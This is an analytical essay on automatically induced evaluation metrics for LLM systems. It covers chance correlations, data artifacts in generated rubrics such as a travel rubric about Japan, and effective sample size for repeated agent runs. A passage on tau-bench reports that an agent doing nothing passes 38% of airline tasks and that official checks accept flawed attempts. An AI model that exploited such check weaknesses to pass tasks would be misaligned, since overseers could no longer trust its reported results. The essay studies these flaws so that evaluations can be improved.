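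They then shuffled the colon labels at random 20 times, so that no gene could predict them. The uncorrected error rate for a rule that used 128 genes was still close to zero. The corrected rate was between 40% and 45%, about what an uninformative rule should get.

The correction is to repeat every step that uses the labels, each time without the examples held back for testing. In metric induction, those steps include writing the criteria and tuning the judges' prompts as well as fitting the regression. A team that generates its criteria from all the labels and then cross-validates only the regression makes the same mistake as the gene researchers.

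Significance tests have the same weakness, including the one AutoMetrics uses to warn its users. If a team computes the p-value on the same labels it used to select the metrics, a sum of noise metrics will often appear significant.

Ryan and colleagues chose AutoMetrics' settings on the development sets, which could have inflated the scores on those sets. Comparing the development and test scores of the chosen settings shows little sign of this. With Qwen3-32B as judge, tau fell from 0.474 in development to 0.382 in testing on product descriptions and from 0.387 to 0.342 on chatbot answers, barely changed on code edits, and rose on sentence simplification and travel plans. They chose among a handful of settings, so chance could inflate the best score much less than it could in a choice among dozens of metrics.

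### What happened on the small datasets

To find out which candidates were useful, Ryan and colleagues ran AutoMetrics on the development sets with only the older metrics, only the generated ones, or both.

| Dataset | Older metrics only | Generated metrics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Gym (travel plans, 37 training examples) | 0.258 | 0.433 | 0.329 |
| EvalGen (product descriptions, 57 training examples) | 0.389 | 0.503 | 0.474 |
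| SimpEval (simplified sentences) | 0.238 | 0.276 | 0.275 |
| HelpSteer2 (chatbot answers) | 0.376 | 0.308 | 0.387 |
| RealHumanEval (code edits) | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.152 |

Adding the older metrics lowered tau on the two smallest training sets, by 0.104 on Co-Gym and by 0.029 on EvalGen, though the EvalGen drop is about as large as the variation between runs. It helped on HelpSteer2, which has more than 20,000 examples in all. If the regression could filter out useless candidates, adding metrics should not cause a drop as large as the one on Co-Gym.

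The number of candidates that retrieval passed to the regression had a similar effect. On Co-Gym, tau was highest with 5 candidates (0.385) and lower with 20 (0.302) or 30 (0.329). On code edits, it rose steadily from 0.124 with 5 candidates to 0.152 with 30. Keeping only one metric was also risky on small sets, because the result depends more on a lucky choice than when several metrics are averaged. On EvalGen, a single metric averaged 0.353 ± 0.23 across runs, compared with 0.474 ± 0.03 for five metrics.

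The main results come from the test sets. The "best older metric" is the one that did best on the validation data. MetaMetrics is an earlier system that combines a fixed set of older metrics using a regression built from many small decision trees.

| Dataset | Best older metric | MetaMetrics | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpEval | 0.246 | 0.127 | 0.316 ± 0.02 | 0.321 ± 0.04 |
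| HelpSteer2 | 0.327 | 0.204 | 0.342 ± 0.01 | 0.324 ± 0.01 |
| EvalGen | 0.193 | −0.214 | 0.382 ± 0.05 | 0.334 ± 0.06 |
| RealHumanEval | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.145 ± 0.00 | 0.160 ± 0.00 |
| Co-Gym | 0.074 | −0.119 | 0.365 ± 0.08 | −0.034 ± 0.17 |

MetaMetrics has a negative tau only on the two smallest datasets. A regression that fitted noise should average 0 on new data, and it can easily score −0.1 or −0.2 on a small test set. The best older metric also did poorly on Co-Gym, at 0.074. On a set this small, a validation score of 0.24 or more would not have shown that the winning metric was good.

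AutoMetrics reached 0.365 on Co-Gym with Qwen3-32B as judge but −0.034 with GPT-4o-mini. A weaker judge can't fully explain the drop, because a plain GPT-4o-mini judge, given only the question that the human raters answered, scored 0.199 on the same test plans, and a method that divides the question into three criteria without using any labels scored 0.185. The GPT-4o-mini version of AutoMetrics, which had learned from 37 labels, did worse than both, although the margins of error overlap slightly. On the validation plans, the four kinds of generated metric that AutoMetrics uses had averages between 0.45 and 0.51 with GPT-4o-mini and between 0.43 and 0.56 with Qwen3-32B, so a team could not have predicted from those scores that the combined metric would fail on the test plans with GPT-4o-mini but not with Qwen3-32B.

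All the Co-Gym figures are less certain than their margins suggest. The dataset has 72 rated plans, so after training at most 35 remain for development and testing together. Even if all 35 were in the test set, the standard error of tau for an uninformative metric would be about 0.12. The published margins don't include this error because they measure variation between five runs on the same plans. For example, the older metrics' development score on Co-Gym has a margin of ±0.00 because these metrics are fixed and give the same score on every run, but that score would vary with a different set of plans.

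### Are the older metrics noisier?

Ryan and colleagues hypothesize that the losses on Co-Gym and EvalGen occur because older metrics are noisy predictors on tasks they weren't designed for, and can correlate with a few labels by chance. They suggest that generated criteria are less noisy, and that a larger training set helps the regression filter out metrics that correlate only by chance.

The ablation can't establish this, because Co-Gym and EvalGen differ from the other datasets in more than size. None of the older metrics was designed for travel plans or product descriptions, so they may be of little use there however many labels a team has. An experiment that varied the number of training examples within a dataset gives better evidence. On RealHumanEval, which also has no purpose-built metric, generated metrics alone did better than the full collection with 10 or 20 training examples,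 but the full collection did better with more than 80. The task and the metrics stayed the same, so this reversal is what we would expect if the older metrics carry some real signal that chance correlations hide in small samples.

The selection rule may explain part of the difference. It excludes generated metrics with negative weights but can keep older ones, so an older metric can be selected because of a chance correlation in either direction. The calculation for 19 noise metrics and 37 labels gives a typical best correlation of 0.24 if either direction counts and 0.21 if only positive correlations count. This advantage is too small to account for a loss of 0.104.

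A direct test would add random noise metrics and count how often the regression selects them, or shuffle the labels and count how often it selects any metric. The hypothesis is plausible and fits most of the results, but without such a test, Ryan and colleagues have not distinguished it from the alternative that older metrics are just a poor match for new tasks.

### Why 80 labels is not a general threshold

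The claim that AutoMetrics needs only about 80 labels comes from the same experiment. Ryan and colleagues trained it on 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 examples from three datasets, and on 320 and 640 from the two larger ones, and measured tau on the full test sets. Performance levelled off after about 80 examples in all three. They attribute most of the shortfall below that to the high variance of a regression fitted to so few points. They therefore set AutoMetrics to leave out the older metrics when there are fewer than 80 examples, although their released package does so for datasets of up to 100 rows.

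A plateau shows where this system stops improving as labels are added. Performance can level off because the judge is inconsistent, people disagree with one another, or the generator can't make use of more examples. Ryan and colleagues limit their claim to the current design and acknowledge that a more sophisticated method might benefit from more data. Despite the plateau, chance correlations remain at 80 labels. The typical best of 19 noise metrics still has a tau of 0.16 at that size, higher than the 0.145 that AutoMetrics achieved on code edits with Qwen3-32B.

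The number of labels needed therefore depends on the strength of the real signal, which a team usually doesn't know in advance. By the same formula, a metric with a true tau of 0.38 matches the typical best of 19 noise metrics at about 17 labels. A metric with a true tau of 0.145 needs about 97 labels to match it, and more to exceed it reliably.

The three datasets are also not much like the situation the number is supposed to cover. For two of them, SimpEval and HelpSteer2, the collection already contained purpose-built metrics. Co-Gym and EvalGen, where the older metrics did harm, were too small to include. The count also holds only if each label adds its own information, which 80 rollouts on a few tasks would not do.

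### Generated criteria have seen the labels too

Leaving out the older metrics reduces the number of candidates that can match the labels by chance, but the remaining ones can still do so. The older metrics predate the labels, so anyone can count how many the system tried. Generated criteria come from a model that searches the good and bad outputs for differences. The model may evaluate any number of differences and output only ten, with no record of the rest.

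A search through many features can easily find some that match the verdicts by chance. Suppose a model compares five good travel plans with five bad ones, and some feature, such as a mention of the weather, has a 50% chance of appearing in each plan, regardless of quality. About 11% of the time, treating the feature as a sign of either a good plan or a bad one will give the right verdict on at least eight of the ten plans. Among 50 such features, we should expect five or six to match the verdicts this closely. Both directions count because the model can write a criterion that rewards either including the feature or leaving it out.

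Two things limit chance correlations. The model's background knowledge of travel plans makes it unlikely to propose a nonsensical criterion, which is probably the main reason generated metrics are less noisy. It also writes each criterion from only some of the training outputs, so the rest provide a partial check. But a plausible criterion can still correlate with the labels by chance, and the regression then scores it on training data that includes the outputs it was based on.

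The judge with labelled examples in its prompt is the most vulnerable to chance correlations, because AutoMetrics picks those examples to fit the training labels and the regression then ranks the judge on the same labels. In the published EvalGen run, this judge received the second-largest weight of the five metrics. On validation data for product descriptions, judges of this kind averaged a tau of 0.145, the lowest of the eight kinds of generated metric that Ryan and colleagues compared. Selection bias would produce this contrast, but the evidence is weak because it compares one run with an average of five, the same figures appear for a medical dataset and may be a copying error, and this kind of judge had the highest validation score of all on Co-Gym.

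## How features of the data get written into the criteria

Unlike a chance correlation, an artifact of how the data were made doesn't go away when a team collects more data in the same way. If most of the good travel plans in a dataset are for one country, a language model that writes criteria from those plans can write details of that country into the metric.

### From examples to wording

AutoMetrics uses three kinds of language model call to get from labelled outputs to scores, and Ryan and colleagues published the instructions for each. In the first, the model identifies the axes of variation between high-scoring and low-scoring outputs. The instructions specify that the axes should be informative and useful for improving the system, but they don't require the model to check whether a difference would matter for a request outside the examples.

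A model that follows these instructions well will name whatever separates the two groups. It could be that the good travel plans allow realistic time between stops, or that they all happen to be for winter trips. With only a few outputs in each group, both descriptions can fit, and the model can use only its general knowledge of travel to choose between them.

The second call turns an axis into a rubric. The model again receives good and bad outputs, along with the axis's title and description. The five score descriptions need concrete detail, and the examples are the most readily available source of it.

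The third call is to the judge, which is given the new output, the task description, the measure's wording and the score range. It isn't given the examples used to write the measure, so it can't check which phrases describe quality in general and which describe a single training output.

Several of the published metrics contain what look like traces of their examples. One criterion for product descriptions includes the sentence "Good examples omit product drawbacks", although the judge has no such examples. It gives "may clog pores" as a sample drawback, and a rubric from the same run mentions dry skin and a smudge-proof formula, so the wording leans towards cosmetics. A judge prompt for code edits, which an optimiser rewrote using the labelled data, contains a warning against "arbitrary values like 'b = 8'". A capable judge can probably ignore details like these when they don't apply, but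 that is harder when they define the levels of a rubric.

### A travel rubric about Japan

For Co-Gym, the set of rated travel plans, one published run of AutoMetrics gave its largest weight to a rubric called "Cultural and Local Integration". The title is sensible, since a good plan should include things that are particular to the destination. The descriptions of the levels are much narrower:

| Score | Local experiences | Food | Traditions | Links |
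|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No authentic suggestions | None | Not mentioned |
| 2 | One or two generic ones | Vague | Missing, such as "no mention of KFC for Christmas" | Missing |
| 3 | One or two specific ones, such as Jigokudani Monkey Park | One or two dishes, such as miso ramen | Some, such as KFC at Christmas | Few |
| 4 | Three or four, such as snow monkeys and winter illuminations | Two or three, such as KFC at Christmas or a local ramen shop | Included, such as Christmas markets in Hokkaido | One or two |
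| 5 | Five or more | Three or more, described in detail | Fully integrated, such as KFC at Christmas and illuminations in Sapporo | Three or more |

Eating KFC fried chicken at Christmas is a custom in Japan. Jigokudani is a valley where wild monkeys bathe in hot springs, and Sapporo is the main city of Hokkaido, the country's northern island. Every level above the lowest refers to Japan in winter.

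For example, an imaginary travel plan covers five days on the Hawaiian island of Kauai in late March, on a student budget. It includes a hike in Waimea Canyon, a walk past the taro fields at Hanalei, the Friday art night in Hanapēpē and the celebrations for Prince Kūhiō, whose holiday falls on 26 March. It recommends saimin noodles, poke and shave ice, and names an inexpensive place for each, but it has no links.

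The four experiences put this plan at level 4, and the food could put it at level 5. The Prince Kūhiō celebrations are the kind of seasonal tradition the rubric is supposed to reward, but a judge that reads the examples literally could put the plan at level 2 for leaving out KFC. The lack of links also points to level 2, and adding three links would raise the final score without improving the trip. The rubric has no rule for combining these levels, so the final score could reasonably be anything from 2 to 4.

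A strong judge model would probably treat KFC as only an example. The number of links is harder to discount because it is a requirement. Some travellers want links, but the preference is far from universal. For example, a criterion that AutoMetrics produced for product descriptions lists links among the "disallowed elements".

The set of five metrics that includes this rubric has a tau of 0.4301, above the average of 0.365 that AutoMetrics reached on Co-Gym's test plans with the same judge model. It is unclear from the published example which plans the 0.4301 comes from. In any case, a user would have no reason to suspect a problem from the number, and a tau this high on a few dozen plans would normally avoid AutoMetrics' warning about statistical significance.

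The weights help explain why the correlation didn't expose the fault. Each weight is proportional to the metric's correlation with the training labels, so the rubric with the KFC references, which has the largest weight, must have correlated with those labels more strongly than the other four metrics. The same set has a one-sentence criterion for nearly the same quality. It asks for authentic local traditions, cuisine and regional activities, and doesn't mention Japan or links. Its weight is 0.1927, compared with 0.1963 for the rubric, a difference of about 2%. The general wording and the Japanese wording therefore performed almost equally well on these labels, and only a different mix of destinations could have separated them. Together, the two metrics account for 43% of the sum of the published weights.

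More detailed wording doesn't reliably improve agreement elsewhere either. With Qwen3-32B as judge, Ryan and colleagues' one-sentence criteria had an average tau of 0.281 over 31 kinds of rating, and their five-level rubrics averaged 0.263. With GPT-4o-mini, over 12 kinds, the averages were 0.426 and 0.434. Writing out five levels also gives the model more room to copy details from the examples.

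The rubric's details about Japan, such as the snow monkeys, may have come from a highly rated plan for a winter trip there among the 37 training examples. The rubric alone can't establish this, because a language model can mention snow monkeys without an example that includes them. Another judge in the set works from nine labelled plans, and the three that Ryan and colleagues print are for Hong Kong, Kauai and Yangzhou. The Hong Kong example offers some indirect support for the idea that wording came from the plans. A user who wanted to spend less money received a list of Michelin-starred restaurants and gave it a 1, and the rubric's description of a score of 1 includes "luxury dining for a budget trip". The set's criterion on accommodation also mentions ryokans, which are traditional Japanese inns.

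### When comments replace scores

Zhu and colleagues' experience with AutoLibra suggests that the topic of a task is hard to keep out of the criteria even when a method is built on written comments. A comment identifies what the person liked or disliked, which a rating does not, so AutoLibra should be less likely than a method built on ratings to treat the topic as a reason for the person's judgment.

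AutoLibra first breaks each comment into aspects. An aspect consists of something the agent did, what the person said about it, and whether the feedback was positive or negative. One user praised an agent for producing a consistent itinerary but complained that it froze at the end, which gives one positive aspect and one negative. AutoLibra then groups similar aspects from all the trajectories, and each group becomes a metric with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour.

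To group the aspects, Zhu and colleagues first converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and clustered nearby embeddings with the standard k-means algorithm. The clusters mostly followed the tasks rather than the behaviours, probably because comments about the same task, such as booking flights, share many words even when one concerns a wrong date and another a slow reply.

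They switched to a language model and told it to group only very similar behaviours, but not to limit a metric to one website or character. They found that this made the metrics more concrete while keeping them applicable across tasks. AutoMetrics' published instructions for writing axes and rubrics contain no equivalent restriction.

The data came from four main sources. Co-Gym supplied 197 trajectories with comments from the agents' users. The researchers commented on 100 trajectories from each of three other collections: Sotopia, in which agents play characters in social situations, and WebArena and WebVoyager, in which they use websites. They held out a random 20% of the trajectories and measured coverage, the share of aspects for which the system had a matching metric and its judge reached the same verdict as the person who commented. Coverage by the best sets of metrics ranged from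 60% on Sotopia to 88% on the two web collections. Coverage of the held-out comments was less than 5% lower.

This small drop is good evidence that the metrics apply to new comments of the same kind. It is weaker evidence that they apply to new tasks, because a random split of trajectories can leave the same websites and social situations on both sides. Zhu and colleagues also had people check samples from every step of the process except grouping, with average agreement of at least 90% for each step checked. Checking the grouping step, which involved more than 400 aspects, would have taken people too long, but task topics are most likely to get into the metrics at that step.

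In an experiment with the puzzle game Baba Is AI, researchers induced metrics from 6 of the 40 tasks and revised the agent's prompt to improve its scores on those metrics. The agent's success rate on the other 34 tasks rose from 33% to 53%. The metrics therefore captured problems that the tasks shared, although people wrote the new prompts and could leave out anything that seemed too specific.

Narrow metrics appeared despite the instruction. One metric for MiniHack, a collection of dungeon games, is called "Giant Rats Encounter Handling", and a set for web browsing includes "Wish Cart Accuracy". Zhu and colleagues expected some metrics to concern only one or two tasks. AutoLibra can tolerate such metrics better than AutoMetrics because AutoLibra's judge may mark a metric as not applicable, and the final score then ignores it. The Japanese travel rubric, by contrast, gives every plan a number.

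People can make the same mistake when they write rules from a few examples. In the MiniHack experiment, the researchers instructed the agent to explore eastward in one corridor task, where the exit was always to the east. This advice failed on related held-out tasks, where the exit could be to the west.

### Templates, models and labels

Artifacts can come from the topic of the tasks, but any step that produces an example or its label can also introduce a feature that ends up in the criteria.

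Criteria can pick up features of the data that come from the prompt template. The product descriptions in EvalGen all respond to nearly the same prompt, which supplies customer reviews and asks for an active voice, the product's benefits and a call to action. AutoMetrics' criteria on the call to action and the use of reviews partly restate that prompt. This is reasonable as long as the prompt stays the same. If the company later decides that its descriptions should not urge people to buy, the metric will keep rewarding those that do.

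The method used to make bad examples adds its own patterns to the data. The best-known case, from before LLM judges, is the natural language inference dataset SNLI. To build it, crowd workers read a picture caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) showed that the workers had taken shortcuts. For a false sentence, they often added a negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a true one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". As a result, a simple classifier could label about 67% of the sentences correctly without the caption.

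The workers were following their instructions, and each sentence was fine on its own. The artifact arose because many people solved the same writing problem in the same few ways. A language model that writes hundreds of bad answers has a similar task and may well vary its methods even less. If it usually makes an answer worse by removing a paragraph, a second model comparing the good and bad answers can reasonably infer that completeness is what matters.

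Good examples can also carry traits of the model that generated them. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, explain why a metric may score some models' outputs higher for reasons other than quality. A reference-free metric takes the same input as the system under evaluation and scores possible outputs. A text generator does this too when it produces text, so the metric is in effect a second generator, and the output it scores highest is the one it would have produced.

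One of the metrics they tested, Prism-src, makes this explicit by scoring a translation by how probable it is under a particular translation model. They searched for the translations it rated highest. For a German sentence about a man who isn't ill but has a bad hangover, the search produced "he has only one powerful cat", because the German word *Kater* can mean "hangover" or "tomcat". Prism-src gave this translation −0.4 and the correct human one −1.6, where higher is better.

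The preference extended to outputs that had not been optimised for the metrics. For German to English, only one ordinary translation system scored lower on Prism-src than the human translations. QuestEval, a metric for summaries, rated nearly all the systems above the human summaries. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that the metrics and the systems had learned the same patterns from the same training data. A third metric, COMET-QE, was less biased, which they attribute to its training on human judgments, including judgments of human translations.

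These metrics predate current LLM judges, but there is related evidence about such judges. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where the model that wrote a system's training data is related to the model that judges the system, either because they are the same model, one derives from the other, or they belong to the same family. In the experiments, judges tended to favour systems trained on data from a related model. Li and colleagues also found this bias harder to detect than previously known biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

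In metric induction, the same relationship can affect the criteria as well as the scores. For example, Tkachenko and colleagues filter criteria by comparing a stronger and a weaker model. A criterion that merely describes the stronger model's style would pass this filter. They did not report such a case, but the comparison does not rule it out.

Simulated users may also introduce spurious features into the criteria, though the evidence for this is weaker. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and in Sotopia, models play the characters on both sides of a conversation. If a simulated customer always states every requirement in the first message, the agent has no reason to ask questions, and criteria induced from these conversations could omit the ability to ask good ones or even penalise it. AutoLibra's instruction not to limit a metric to one character guards against the most obvious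 form of the problem, but not against habits that all the simulated characters share.

Finally, the labelling rule determines what counts as good. Co-Gym's users rated the final outcome of their session, which was normally a travel plan. One user wrote only that they would go to Yangzhou, and the recorded outcome was a polite message asking how many days they planned to stay. The user rated it 2. The message deserved no more than that as a finished plan, but it was a sensible reply to such a vague request. A model given this message as a bad example may treat asking for missing information as a fault.

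### Faults that the rubric writer brings along

A rubric can have flaws that don't come from the data. *RubricBench*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), shows how large this separate problem is, because both people and models wrote their rubrics from the instruction alone, so differences between good and bad answers could not have misled them.

The benchmark contains 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. The researchers selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. For each instruction, expert annotators wrote between 2 and 10 yes-or-no requirements, and a senior reviewer merged two independent versions. The researchers then had each judge choose the better answer without a rubric, with a rubric it had generated, and with the human-written rubric.

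| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Some judges without a rubric did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so appearances were misleading them. Rubrics the judges wrote themselves helped, but human-written rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. The gap was nearly as large for the strongest models as for GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that a more capable judge doesn't automatically write better criteria.

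Human evaluators also did worse with the generated rubrics. On 100 of the pairs, they chose correctly 92% of the time with the human rubrics but only 61% with Gemini's. Because the same evaluators used both, most of this loss must come from the rubrics rather than from how people applied them.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the rubrics item by item. Depending on the method, between 54% and 76% of the generated items matched nothing in the human rubric, and the generated rubrics included between 26% and 54% of the human requirements. The researchers call the unmatched items hallucinations, which is too strong, because two careful people could write different valid requirements for the same instruction. The missing requirements are more worrying, given how much accuracy improves when a judge has them.

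The examples show what generated rubrics tend to omit. One user asks how much 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to point this out and ask for the rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic on an assumed rate, so it rewards an answer that picks 3% without asking. Another user wants Java code that converts every SQL query to a different database system, which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric requires the answer to say so and define a workable subset. The generated one instead requires a software library that the user never mentioned.

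In both cases the model treated the request as feasible and complete, and based its requirements on its own version of a typical solution. More computation didn't correct this. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, but using eight human requirements instead of two raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy from 75.4% to 85.3%.

Faults that come from the training data call for different evidence than faults that come from the model. If a rubric mentions snow monkeys because the travel plans it was learned from mention them, a new set of plans for other destinations should produce different wording. An assumption that comes from the model is likely to reappear whatever the plans are about, and labels can correct it only if they include cases where it fails, such as a user who rewards an honest question.

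A single metric generated by AutoMetrics can contain details from the examples and details added by the model that wrote the prompt. One judge prompt contains a warning against "b = 8" and an instruction to imagine code for medical devices, financial transactions or autonomous vehicles, where one error could be catastrophic. The labels recorded only whether programmers had accepted a suggested edit while they worked. The odd variable probably came from an example, but the high-stakes settings more likely came from the model.

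## Why more synthetic data from the same few sources makes it worse

Ryan and colleagues warn practitioners that generating many examples from a few sources may yield a metric that measures "dataset artifacts rather than system quality". They gave this warning after running an agent again on the same tasks to get more data for their airline metric. More data is the obvious remedy for a small training set, such as the 37 examples that produced the travel rubric referring to Japan, and rerunning an agent is an easy way to get it.

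They offer this as advice and ran no experiment that varied the number of rollouts against the number of tasks. The advice also combines three claims that need separate evidence: that the extra data add little information, that they make artifacts look certain, and that they give a flexible learner more chances to fit the source.

### The airline metric

The eight runs on each of the 25 airline requests used temperatures of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at 0 it nearly always chooses the most probable one. These settings are all low, so the eight runs on a request probably differed little unless a small early change, or the simulated customer, changed the course of the conversation.

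The benchmark's database check marked each of the 200 trajectories as a success or a failure. AutoMetrics used only generated metrics, but more than usual, with 20 single-criterion judges and 8 rubrics. If it also kept the two default judges that draw directly on labelled examples, there were 30 candidates. The regression selected five, and the system dropped two because their weights were negative. The other three had an overall tau of 0.2469.

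| Metric | Weight | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Membership benefits (rubric) | 0.0803 | Correct baggage allowance, insurance eligibility and compensation for the customer's tier |
| Escalation (rubric) | 0.0599 | Transfer to a human agent at policy limits, for exceptions and for unclear requests |
| Policy compliance (one sentence) | 0.0567 | Following airline rules, with basic-economy cancellations as the only example |

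Much of this is airline policy. The policy τ-bench gives its agent ties free bags to membership tier and cabin, and restricts cancellations of basic-economy tickets. Those rules apply to every customer, so a metric that checks them should also work on new requests.

Other parts of the rubrics don't match the policy. The membership rubric lists cancelling a business-class booking without checking for insurance as an error, but the policy always lets customers cancel business-class bookings. Its top level rules out compensation certificates for regular members without insurance, although the policy allows them for regular members who fly business class. The escalation rubric has a larger problem. The policy tells the agent to deny requests that break the rules and transfer only those outside the scope of its actions. The rubric instead gives a 2 to an agent that fails to transfer a request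 to change a flight's destination or to cancel an uninsured basic-economy ticket, so an agent that correctly refuses such a request and ends the conversation could score badly.

The wording doesn't show whether these mistakes came from the 25 requests or from the model that wrote the rubrics. However, the labels may explain why a rubric that confuses refusing with transferring could still correlate with success.

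### An agent that does nothing

τ-bench compares the final database with the correct one and, on some tasks, also checks the agent's messages for required text. Some requests are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse. The correct final database is then the same as the initial one, so an agent that never replies passes if the task also requires no text.

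Zhu, Jin and colleagues ran such an agent in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. It passed only 6% of the shop tasks, because most of those require a change to the database.

The weakness persists in τ²-bench, the benchmark's successor. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating automatic checks for agent tasks, tested τ²-bench's official check on 146 airline and banking tasks. On 23 of them, all airline tasks, an agent that did nothing earned full marks. On another 33, the check rejected an idle agent but accepted at least one attempt that was slightly wrong, such as one that skipped a required step. On average, it caught only 53% of these slightly wrong attempts.

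An agent that does nothing passes 38 per cent of the 50 tasks, or 19, so a random half of the benchmark would contain nine or ten of them. On these tasks, refusing, transferring the customer and saying nothing all leave the database unchanged and get the same label. A model that compares successes with failures could easily treat transferring at the limits of policy as good service.

All three surviving metrics mostly reward restraint: withholding benefits from people who don't qualify, passing requests on and not making forbidden cancellations. The published metrics don't show whether this is because good service at an airline with strict rules requires restraint or because the labels give credit for leaving the database unchanged.

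Some labels are wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of agent results on the benchmark, reports known problems with 24 of the 50 tasks, including incorrect answer keys, ambiguous descriptions and contradictions with the policy. A random sample of 25 tasks should include about 12 of these. An incorrect answer key affects all eight labels for that request, so running the agent more often doesn't average out the error.

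### Little new information

Statisticians measure the overlap between related examples with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent examples that would carry as much information. Its formula follows from splitting the variation in the labels into two parts. Some requests are easier than others, which gives a variance σ_b² between tasks. The agent also sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on the same request, which gives a variance σ_w² within tasks. The within-task correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks:

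ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

All runs on a request have the same outcome if ρ is 1, while if ρ is 0, the outcome of one run doesn't help predict the outcome of the next run on that request.

Now take k tasks with m rollouts each, so that n = km. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of the average result as

Var = σ_b² / k + σ_w² / n

Write σ² for the total variance, so that σ_b² = ρσ² and σ_w² = (1 − ρ)σ², and replace k with n/m:

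Var = (σ² / n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The average of N independent examples has a variance of σ² / N. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

N = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 8 rollouts per task and a ρ of 0.8, the 200 airline trajectories are equivalent to 200 / 6.6, or about 30, independent ones. If the team ran each of the same 25 requests 80 times, the 2,000 trajectories would be equivalent to about 31. More runs of the same requests could never raise the number above k/ρ, which is 31.25.

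The value of 0.8 is an assumption, since Ryan and colleagues did not report ρ. We can estimate it for other agents on the same benchmark, because its developer, the company Sierra, publishes how often an agent succeeds once (pass^1) and how often it succeeds in both of two runs on the same task (pass^2). Writing p for pass^1, the correlation is

ρ = (pass^2 − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Sierra's *tau-bench* code repository lists a pass^1 of 0.325 and a pass^2 of 0.233, which give a ρ of 0.58, for an agent that used GPT-4o and alternated reasoning with actions, as Ryan and colleagues' agent did. A copy of the results in Ecosyste.ms' *τ-bench* entry includes two simpler agents, whose scores give a ρ of 0.46 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.40 with GPT-4o. A ρ of 0.8 is therefore at the pessimistic end, although the low temperatures may have made the runs in the airline experiment more alike than these agents'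 runs.

| Within-task correlation ρ | 200 trajectories, 25 tasks | 2,000 trajectories, same 25 tasks | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65 | 81 | 83 |
| 0.4 | 53 | 61 | 63 |
| 0.6 | 38 | 41 | 42 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 31 | 31 |
| 1.0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The exact value hardly affects the conclusion. Generating ten times as many rollouts adds at most 16 effective examples in any row of this table, whereas 200 trajectories from 200 different requests would count as 200 effective examples.

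Mustahsan and colleagues measured ρ by running most of their agents 64 times on each question. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, and from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. GPT-5 had a higher ρ than GPT-4o on all three of GAIA's difficulty levels. The gap was largest on the hardest level, where ρ was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. They consider a high ρ desirable because it means the agent behaves predictably, but it also makes repeated runs less useful for learning a metric, since each extra run adds less information.

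Their variance formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of runs, n, among tasks. The term σ_w² / n is the same however the runs are divided, so only using more tasks can reduce the variance. In their example, the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. With 400 runs, testing 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing 10 tasks 40 times each.

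The formula for N is for an average. For a correlation between a metric and its labels, ρ is approximately the metric's within-task correlation multiplied by the labels' within-task correlation, if the metric and labels are unrelated. A metric that responds to differences between runs of the same task therefore loses less information than the table suggests. But the table applies in full to the metrics that should worry us, those that depend only on the request, because their within-task correlation is 1.

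Adding a second generating model may not add an independent source. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested language models on open-ended requests from real users and found that each model repeated itself and that different models gave strikingly similar answers. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1.0. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver. The effective sample size formula applies here too, with models in place of tasks, so if different models tend to give similar answers, 1,250 answers from 25 models can contain only a few different ideas.

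### More certainty than the data support

A shortage of information would be less dangerous if the usual warnings revealed it. But a standard significance test takes the number of rows as the number of independent examples. The following p-values come from the usual formulas for Kendall's tau, and Ryan and colleagues did not report them. For labels without ties, the standard error is the one used for the 37 travel plans. For success-or-failure labels and a tau that adjusts for ties, it is

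√( 2(n + 1) / (3n(n − 1)) )

| Examples assumed independent | Tau of 0.20, no ties | Tau of 0.20, success or failure | Tau of 0.2469, success or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 53 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.00003 | 0.0006 | 0.00002 |

With 25 independent examples, a tau of 0.20 could easily arise by chance. If a team treats 200 related trajectories as independent, the same tau has a p-value below 0.0001 without ties and below 0.001 with them. AutoMetrics warns its users when p is above 0.05, so it would give no warning if p were calculated from all 200 trajectories.

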